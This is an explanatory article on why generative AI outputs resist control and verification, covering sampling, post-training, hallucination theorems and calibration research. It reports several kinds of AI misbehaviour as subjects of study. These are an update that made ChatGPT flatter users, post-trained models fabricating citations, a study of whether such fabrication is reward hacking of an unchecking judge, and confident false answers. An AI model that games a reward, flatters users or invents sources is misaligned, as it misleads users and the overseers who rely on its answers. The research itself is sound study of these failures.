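# Why generative AI outputs are hard for humans to control and verify

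## How generative models produce output, and what it means to control or verify it

A generative model is a program that learns the patterns in a large body of data and uses them to produce new text, images or code. Feuerriegel, Hartmann and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI*, contrast this with the older task of sorting inputs into classes, such as spam and not spam. A sorting model only has to learn the boundary between the classes, while a generative model approximates the distribution of the data itself, meaning how probable each possible text or picture is, and can then draw new examples from it.

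The model is only one part of what people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Language models generate text one piece at a time. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains.

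### From a question to an answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of first author Adam Tauman Kalai. They asked it to answer only if it knew, and to give just the day and month.

Software first cuts such a question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The model computes a score for every token on the list, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampler then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, and appends it to the text. The whole calculation runs again on the longer text, and again, until the draw produces a special token that marks the end. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is therefore a product:

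P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor concerns which token is likely to come next, not Kalai's actual date of birth. If the training text firmly established that date, the model will assign nearly all the probability to the right tokens. If it didn't, the probability is spread over many plausible dates and the sampler picks one. Kalai and colleagues tried three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The finished answer also doesn't show how the probability was spread, so "15-06" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 99% or 3%.

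Kalai and colleagues attribute a language model's errors to fitting it to the distribution of language, regardless of the order in which it produces words. They caution against blaming token-by-token generation, since people also speak one word at a time.

The operator of a system can make the draw more or less random through a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax, so the probability of token i is proportional to exp(scoreᵢ / T). Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At T = 0 the sampler always takes the top token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes two further settings that exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from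 the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

Asking a model the same question twice usually produces different answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) examined repeated runs of two small models and found that almost every run at a temperature of 0.7 produced a new text. Even at temperature 0, about 24% of one model's outputs and 9% of the other's were distinct.

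*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. The company's engineers gave one of Alibaba's Qwen models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result very slightly, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

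Both birthplaces are correct, so variation alone doesn't show an error. Repeatability isn't evidence of truth either, because a model that always picks the most likely next token can return the same false birthday every time.

### How training sets the probabilities

In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge collection of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it assigns more probability to the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model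 completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then produced a fairly good imitation of web text that covered the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning as the usual methods today.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on questions paired with good answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). InstructGPT's recipe was the standard one when ChatGPT appeared. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used around a million examples, most of them generated by other models. Given Lambert's line about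 2006, the fully post-trained Tülu 3 replied with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, in two sentences.

Preference training comes next. People look at several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the usual version, the numbers r(A) and r(B) for two answers stand for a predicted choice:

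P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A lead of 2 points means the rater should pick A about 88% of the time. The main model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward only approximates what they want, and hard optimisation tends to produce answers that score well because of errors in the reward. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs of better and worse answers.

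This procedure rewards the outputs that raters choose. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their 40 contractors and the researchers themselves. If those raters can't tell a true date from a false one, their choices won't train the reward model to distinguish them.

A newer kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, does reward correct answers. A program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs code against tests, and the reward depends on the result. This works wherever someone can write the checker. Training methods have since become more elaborate. In his November 2026 edition, Lambert describes developers who train around ten specialist models and then merge their skills into one. But someone still has to supply a reward for each specialist, and for many ordinary questions no program can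 check the answer.

### The contrast with ordinary software

In a conventional program for looking up birthdays, a programmer writes a rule that finds a name in a table and returns the stored date, or "not found" if there isn't one. A tester enters names and compares the results with a specification of what the program should return. When a date is wrong, someone finds and corrects the faulty line of code or record.

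In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, points out that an ordinary program does something because a human specifically programmed it in. Generative systems, by contrast, are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, and the resulting mechanism is a mass of numbers. When such a system summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it used one word rather than another, or why it made a mistake.

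Researchers understand some of what happens inside these models. By 2025, Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model. Amodei guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

The comparison can also make ordinary software sound more reliable than it is, since it is full of bugs and its testers never try every input. But those testers can usually trace a bug to its source, and they usually have a specification of the right output. Testers of generative models often lack both. A question about someone's birthday has one right answer, but much of what a tester might want to check does not. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) found no official standard for how to evaluate these systems' effects on people,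 or for which effects to evaluate. There is also no standard for what counts as sensitive content, since norms differ by culture, region and language. A tester who wants to know whether a model treats a religious dispute acceptably has to choose a specification first, and other people will reasonably object to the choice.

### Control and verification

Control means using training, instructions or filters to shape in advance what a model produces. Verification means determining whether an output meets a standard, such as truth or fairness, after the model has produced it.

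Methods of controlling a model differ a good deal in speed and precision. Training affects everything the model does, but it is slow and has side effects. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation, take effect at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes engineers changing the system prompt on a Sunday night to limit the damage, then starting a return to the previous model that took about another day. It also shows how narrow checks can be. The new model had done well in the company's tests before release, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch it measured flattery.

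An operator can control a model's output without making it easier to verify. For example, a filter that blocks every slur on a list will still let through a false date such as "15-06", because the date contains no forbidden word. The filter doesn't help the user tell whether the answer is true.

The reverse happens too. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT's answer had a wrong title and the year 2002. DeepSeek's placed a different dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Llama's a third at MIT in 2007. The thesis dates from 2001, and none of the three titles was right. Anyone with a library catalogue could establish this in a minute or two, so verification is cheap. Yet years of effort by three large developers had not prevented the error. (None of the three models searched the web, which would probably have helped.)

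Developers can use verification to control a model's output wherever the checks are quick and automatic. A filter can inspect each answer before the user sees it, and a system that can check its own output mechanically can discard failures and try again. Training on verifiable rewards uses automatic checks in a similar way. It is easy to check an answer against a list of slurs, but a program that recognises any false statement about any person would be much harder to write.

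### The argument

Together, these facts raise a concern about relying on human readers to check outputs. Feuerriegel and colleagues gave an early version of the argument in 2023. They wrote that a generative model produces the most probable response, which may not be correct, and that people can't distinguish the output from authentic content or easily verify it. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

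1. Generative models produce some faulty output: false, biased or abusive. *A large audit of everyday use that found no faults would refute this.*
2. Training has not removed the faults. *A training method that brought them to practically zero, on new questions as well as familiar ones, would refute this.*
3. Faulty output looks like good output. *Readers who could reliably pick out the faulty answers from their appearance alone would refute this.*
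4. Readers often lack the knowledge, time or motive to check. *Records of real use in which most readers did check the answers that mattered would refute this.*
5. Therefore a person who only reads the output will miss many of its faults.

The first two premises are in good shape. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems, and concludes that existing techniques reduce failure rates, though not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. InstructGPT is an early case of the same pattern. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the user's own text, training cut the rate of made-up content from 41% to 21%. That is a real gain in control, and it left one answer in five with something invented in it. (The figures are from 2022 and say little about the rate in today's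 models.)

The third and fourth premises are about people as much as machines, and they need a different kind of evidence. The 2026 report finds only early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages people to trust output without enough scrutiny. Whether either premise holds also depends on the reader. Kalai could see immediately that 15 June was wrong, and a programmer may spot a bug that a beginner would miss.

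The "many" in the conclusion depends on volume as well as on the error rate. A system that is right 99% of the time and gives 10,000 answers a day still gets 100 of them wrong. The conclusion also applies only to people who check an output by reading it. When someone runs the code, opens the cited document or calls the registry office, whether they catch the fault depends mostly on how much effort or money the check takes and how often people do it.

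## Hallucination: what it is and why training produces it

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. AI researchers borrowed the word for plausible generated statements that are false or that the user's own source doesn't support. The invented birthdays and dissertation titles are typical examples. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of their work, adds three wrong answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange.

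The word "plausible" rules out gibberish. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that older language models often produced nonsense, which made their errors easy to spot. Purely formal mistakes don't count as hallucinations either. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) treats a call to a software library that doesn't exist as a hallucination, but compares a syntax error to a grammatical mistake.

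### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers usually distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt or a source included in it. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, which anyone can check by looking at the question. An extrinsic hallucination, such as a false birthday, contradicts the training data or the outside world, so checking it requires another source.

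The second half of the definition matters for summaries. Suppose a user supplies a company's annual report and asks for a summary. If the report gives revenue growth of 4% and the summary gives 14%, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds a founding date that the report doesn't mention, the date is unsupported, which is a fault even if it is correct.

A hallucination is different from a lie, which requires the speaker to believe that a statement is false and to want someone else to believe it. A wrong birthday is not evidence of either. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that a model could fabricate a citation without internally representing the difference between real and invented references. Hallucination also differs from fiction because of what the user requested. A made-up birthday is a fault in a biography, but the same sentence would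 be fine if the user had asked for a short story.

Human errors that models repeat are harder to distinguish from hallucinations. Training text contains misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and models reproduce some of them. Judged by content alone, these outputs count as hallucinations because they are false and plausible. But the model copied them instead of making them up, so cleaner data would help.

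Reasoning errors are also borderline cases of hallucination. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The paper calls this a hallucination, whereas *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) puts reasoning errors in a separate category from factual ones. How to fix the error matters more than what to call it, and teaching the model more facts about car washes probably wouldn't help.

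Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to compare the answer with. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) defines a hallucination as a claim that the model's training data doesn't support. Comparing the answer with the world gives different verdicts in several cases:

| The model's answer | False about the world? | Unsupported by the training data? |
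|---|---|---|
| Repeats a misconception common in the training data | Yes | No |
| Names a minister who left office after training ended | Yes | No |
| Guesses a stranger's birthday and happens to be right | No | Yes |
| Credits a real paper with an invented finding | Yes | Yes |

The training-data test makes sense for someone studying what a model has learned. But for a user who needs to write to the minister, the outdated answer is wrong, though adding "as of early 2025" would have made it true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) tries to unite the definitions by treating hallucinations as observable errors in a model's picture of the world. Someone still has to specify whether that world is today's, the one in the training data, or the one in a document the user supplied.

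The invented finding is false on both tests, but a quick check can miss it because the paper exists. Naboulsi calls such citations "misgrounded" and planned to count them separately from citations of papers that don't exist. His automated judge never used the label in tens of thousands of verdicts, so his study doesn't show how common they are. He counted a real paper cited with the wrong year as real, but he counted a real title paired with another paper's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists.

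Some researchers also require that the model state the falsehood confidently. Yona and colleagues, for example, regard a wrong answer with an appropriate hedge as a hypothesis rather than a hallucination. The field hasn't settled on this requirement. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it as confident incorrectness, so two published hallucination rates may measure different things.

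### The Is-It-Valid theorem

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model trained on true statements would generate false ones by relating generation to an easier task, deciding whether a finished statement is valid. They call this the Is-It-Valid problem. It is a classification task like spam filtering, and statisticians already know a lot about when classification fails. They prove that if a language model is calibrated in a weak sense, and possible errors far outnumber valid statements, the share of errors in what it generates will be at least about twice the share of statements, valid or not, that it would misclassify.

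All plausible statements are either valid or errors. V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the number of statements in each. The training data come from a distribution p that contains no errors, so p(E) = 0. Pretraining produces a model with its own distribution, p̂. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to the statements in E.

Now build a test for the sorter. Half of the test statements come from p and are valid. The other half are errors drawn at random from E, each equally likely. To use the language model as a sorter, look up the probability that it gives to each statement. If that is greater than 1/|E|, the sorter accepts the statement as valid, and otherwise it rejects it. The share of test statements it gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem is then:

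err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a date. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the sorter accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. If the model gives these statements 70% and the training distribution gives them 72%, δ is 0.02.

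The proof is short. A sorter can make two kinds of mistake:

- It can accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. Since the sorter accepted it, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- It can reject a valid statement. Suppose the rejected valid statements have probability q in the training distribution, and so make up q/2 of the test. The model must give the whole rejected group a probability of at least q − δ. The valid statements in that group can account for at most |V|/|E|, because there are no more than |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors.

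Adding the two gives the bound.

A single birthday can be used to check the theorem. Suppose the training data never give a certain person's birthday, and the model, which for now cannot answer "I don't know", spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the sorter rejects them all. It is right about the errors but wrong about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

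This argument holds even if the training data contain no falsehoods, because the data are finite. They may contain a million correct birthdays and still offer no way to tell this person's birthday from the other 364 dates. A model that matched p exactly would make no errors, but it would need far more data than anyone has. Real training data do contain errors, which should raise the model's error rate.

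The theorem is only informative if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect that after pretraining. One way to adjust a model is to multiply the probability of every accepted statement by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to one. The quantity δ equals the slope of the training loss as that factor starts to move away from one. If the slope isn't zero, a small change in the factor in one direction would lower the loss, so the model can still be improved easily. There is also some evidence for this in practice, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

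A sorter can also fail because the model is poorly suited to the task. Language models in the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", such a model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both, although one should end with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. The model miscounted the Ds for a similar reason. It receives DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out first and gets the right answer. Better models can remove errors like these, but not errors caused by facts missing from the data, such as a person's birthday.

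### From one birthday to a rate

Real training data cover some people many times and others never. Einstein's birthday is in thousands of documents, while someone else's may appear only in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing from the data using the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, N.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing. When many items in a sample have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up yet, and the share of one-off items is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in that data. A calibrated base model assigns about 20% of its probability to such statements,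 and nearly all of that goes to wrong dates. This is why a base model should err on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once in the training data. The number of these birthdays provides an estimate of how many don't appear at all.

The exact theorem has correction terms, and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

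With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the two corrections before δ come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the error rate must be at least about 18%, less δ. With one million examples, that minimum is under 8%. The bound approaches 20% as the data grow. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate not much above the singleton rate. Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't remove the bound, since the theorem already allows for such answers.

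The theorem also explains why models rarely get capital cities wrong. Every capital appears many times, so the singleton rate is zero and the bound doesn't require any errors. The theorem is worse at explaining errors in academic references. Authors list a paper on their own pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few references should be singletons, yet models have long been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. If that's right, the theorem doesn't account for one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

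### Other results on inevitability

The birthday theorem grew out of a 2024 paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It had no prompts and no option to abstain. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, restate its main result. Let the missing mass be the probability, under the true source of documents, of all the statements that aren't in the training data. Then, with high probability:

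hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − a correction term

In the basic version of the bound, the correction term grows with the amount of training data until the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination. This left open the possibility that a large enough collection of text could eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala solved this problem by adding an assumption about how probability is spread over unseen statements.

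Das and Srivastava do without that assumption. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Under the remaining assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, and a model that hallucinates must be innovating. Making a model less calibrated or training it on more data therefore doesn't prevent hallucination as long as the model still innovates.

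The result depends heavily on one of those remaining assumptions, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that nobody has written down before. So the equivalence between innovation and hallucination holds for arbitrary facts, but much less clearly for anything a model can work out.

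Another line of theory studies what a program can learn from valid examples alone. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a program can eventually generate new valid strings from an unknown language, even when it can't identify the language. But it may do so by keeping to a small, safe part of the language. Similarly, a chatbot that discussed only capital cities could be accurate but would be of little use. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues later made the trade-off between validity and coverage precise. As Kalai and colleagues summarise it, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

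The third group of arguments comes from computability theory, the study of what no program can do. Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly answer, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A language model is a program, so if it must answer yes or no to all such questions, it will get some wrong. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, starts from this result and examines what happens when the system may also abstain.

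A system can avoid all errors by abstaining on every question, so Imamura looks at how many questions it can answer without error. In a formal theory strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, some sentences have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. Imamura shows that no program can always finish, answer yes to every provable sentence and answer no to every disprovable one. The yes-answers of such a program would form a computable set that separates the provable sentences from the disprovable ones, and logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists. An error-free system must therefore abstain on some questions that have a proof or a disproof. This limit does not apply to weaker theories such as arithmetic with addition only.

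Computability arguments don't explain the birthday errors. They apply to unlimited families of hard questions, whereas a list of everyone's birthday is finite and a program could store it. Imamura also says that his theorem gives no estimate of how often real systems hallucinate.

### What "inevitable" means

Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it has a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. This is consistent with their theorem because such a system isn't calibrated. In the one-birthday example, a model that always replies "I don't know" still fails as a sorter of valid and invalid replies, with err_iiv at 1/2. But it puts all its probability on a reply that never follows that question in the training distribution, so δ is 1 and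 the lower bound on its error rate falls below zero.

This is a strong reply to the claim that every language model must hallucinate. It also shows that the theorem has limited reach, because the assistants people use have been through post-training, which can change their calibration a great deal. The theorem explains where the errors first come from, but it doesn't explain why they survive post-training. Part of the reason is that most tests reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

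But abstaining can also discard correct answers. To drop only its wrong answers, a model needs a signal that separates them from its right ones, and calibration doesn't guarantee one. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. They also simulated a more realistic model that is wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its errors to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. They conjecture, without proof, that models may never perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

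Once a search tool has found the right page, the birthday is in the prompt and the model only has to copy it, so the singleton rate of the training data no longer describes what the system can find out. But some birthdays aren't online, and searching won't help a model count letters. The model also has to decide when to search and whether to trust a web page that contradicts what it learned in training.

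Hallucination is therefore inevitable for systems that must answer every question. A system that is allowed to abstain can avoid false answers by answering fewer questions. How many fewer depends on how well it can detect its own errors and what it can look up. No theorem in this literature gives an error rate for a deployed assistant.

### Evidence from inside models

The theorems treat a model as a distribution over text and ignore how it works. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines the mechanism by tracing concept features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports that features for declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and that features for familiar people and things suppress them. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "known entity" features switch off the refusal and it answers basketball. For the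 invented name Michael Batkin, the refusal stays on. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

This suggests how an assistant that can abstain may still hallucinate. A name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact. The researchers saw something like this when they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the model named one he hadn't written. The study examined a few examples in one model in detail, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how many hallucinations it causes.

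In other cases the model has the fact but still answers wrongly. Hu and colleagues wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one detail that ruled out one of them. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" can't be Einstein, but a model may still choose Einstein over Enrico Fermi because Einstein's name and the theory appear together so often. The researchers tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions, without web search, and also asked about the deciding facts separately. The models still made many errors on questions where they answered the separate ones correctly.

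Hu and colleagues explain this with a model in which the more frequent of two associations in the training data determines the output. Their proof assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Their experiments are stronger evidence, and show that some errors come from failing to use a fact, a kind of error the birthday theorem doesn't address.

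*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* sorts such cases by asking the question again with different wording, instructions or sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion. If none does, it calls the error a confabulation. Confabulations were the hardest errors to correct, even when the model received outside information. The test can't prove that the model lacks a fact, because an untried wording may still produce the right answer.

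Naboulsi trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate fabricated citations from real ones using the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. On citations from new questions, the probe scored 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on general true and false statements scored 0.947 on statements of that kind but only 0.434 on citations, which was no better than chance. So the model's internal activity contains a detectable signal for fake citations, distinct from the signal that separates true statements from false ones in general. Naboulsi does not claim that the model "knows" a citation is fake, because a probe can detect a pattern that plays no part in producing the answer.

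### Does post-training reward fake citations?

The same study tested whether post-training makes models fabricate. Naboulsi hypothesized that it does so through reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. If the people or programs that judge answers favor answers with sources but don't check the sources, a fake citation scores as well as a real one. He registered his predictions and methods before running any model.

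He wrote 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third obscure but real ones, and a third works that don't exist. He put them to twelve openly available models. These were three model families, each at four points in training, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning to the finished assistant. Every model answered each question under four prompts:

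- the question alone;
- a request for at least two citations;
- a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than a wrong citation;
- a request for a long answer, with no mention of sources.

This produced 43,200 answers and 40,840 citations. Software looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search then examined the unconfirmed ones.

Post-trained models fabricated much more often than base models. On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fake citation was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% for post-trained models. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be largest on these questions, where a real source exists but is hard to recall, but it was not. A later analysis with three more models did not find this pattern either.

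The prompts had a clearer effect. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer raised it only to about 45%, so length doesn't explain the increase. In the original three base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9% to under 1%. These models rarely cite anything, so the low rate is weak evidence that they avoid fabrication. Only 5% of one model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% for its post-trained version. A fourth base model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, fabricated more when asked for citations.

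To test whether a judge that doesn't check citations would reward this, Naboulsi trained a small preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format. The model had no information about whether a cited work existed. It scored the post-trained answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward like this would favour answers with more citations, real or fake, and the plausible look of the fake ones added almost nothing.

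The exact percentages are uncertain. In a sample that Naboulsi alone labelled by hand, the checking procedure caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and its typical mistake was to call a real one fake. The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, so the figures don't carry over to the leading commercial systems. The contrast between prompts is more certain, because it appeared in every reanalysis, although its size varied.

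Most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rewards. This counts against the idea that preference training is the main cause. A simpler explanation fits the results about as well: post-trained models do what the prompt asks, and a model that must supply two sources and can't recall any will make them up. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training, for instance by rewarding one copy of a model for every citation and another only for citations that exist.

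## Confident falsehood: why models answer when they do not know

Kalai and colleagues had told DeepSeek-V3 to give the birthday only if it knew it, yet it gave three wrong dates, all with no hint of doubt. These are confident falsehoods, meaning false answers that show none of the doubt warranted by the model's chance of being right. Gaps in the training data explain why the model couldn't produce the right date, but not why a finished assistant that can reply "I don't know" produces a date anyway. Either the model has no usable signal that its answer is probably wrong, or it has one and its training favours answering regardless, and there is evidence for both possibilities.

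### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers a higher confidence than wrong ones. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". A model needs discrimination to abstain well, but a calibrated model may have none.

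Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A reports 60% confidence in every answer, like the model in the example from Yona and colleagues. Model B reports 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% confidence in the other 40, of which 6 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If both abstain whenever their confidence is below 50%, Model A still answers everything and makes 40 errors. Model B answers 60 questions and makes 6 errors, but also withholds 6 right answers.

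Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Model A scores 0.5, and model B scores about 0.88.

Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, the AUROC was 0.71, and cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. They generated 25,000 artificial answers and drew the confidence scores for right and wrong ones from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble measurements of real models. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so the loss of right answers comes from the overlap, not from poor calibration.

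The 5% in that result is a share of all questions, including the unanswered ones. For every 1,000 questions, the simulated model starts with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. After the cut, it gives 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and abstains on 590. A user would therefore see 410 answers, about 12% of them wrong.

The better a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the fewer right answers it loses by abstaining. At an AUROC of 0.85, the same cut loses about 28% of the right answers, and the loss drops below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues know of no method that comes close to that level on questions that depend heavily on knowledge. These losses follow from the distributions they assumed, and several of the published values come from old models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so newer models may separate their answers better.

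Researchers disagree about whether a much better signal exists inside the models. Yona and colleagues doubt it, because probes trained to detect truth in one setting often fail in another, and an attempt to train models to "confess" worked for intentional safety violations but not for hallucinations. Their opponents reply that models do represent truth internally, but current methods are too crude to read it. Naboulsi's probe gives some support to each side, since it separated fake citations from real ones fairly well, but only after he had trained it on citations.

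### Hedging instead of abstaining

A model that is unsure can also give its best answer and say how unsure it is, as a doctor does when offering a diagnosis as a hypothesis. The patient may still find the diagnosis useful. Yona and colleagues recommend training models to do the same. They call the goal faithful uncertainty, meaning that the uncertainty expressed in an answer should match the model's internal uncertainty.

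Researchers measure a model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question many times. If 6 of 10 new answers agree with the first one, the model's confidence in that answer is 60%. A language model then estimates, from the wording alone, how likely the answer is to be true. The two numbers should be close, but in the birthday example they are far apart, because the three dates contradict each other and each is stated as fact. On a scale where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence and 1 means a perfect match, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

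This goal is easier to reach than accuracy because the model's stated confidence only has to match how consistently it gives an answer. Some errors therefore remain, since a model that gives the same wrong date every time would meet this standard by sounding certain.

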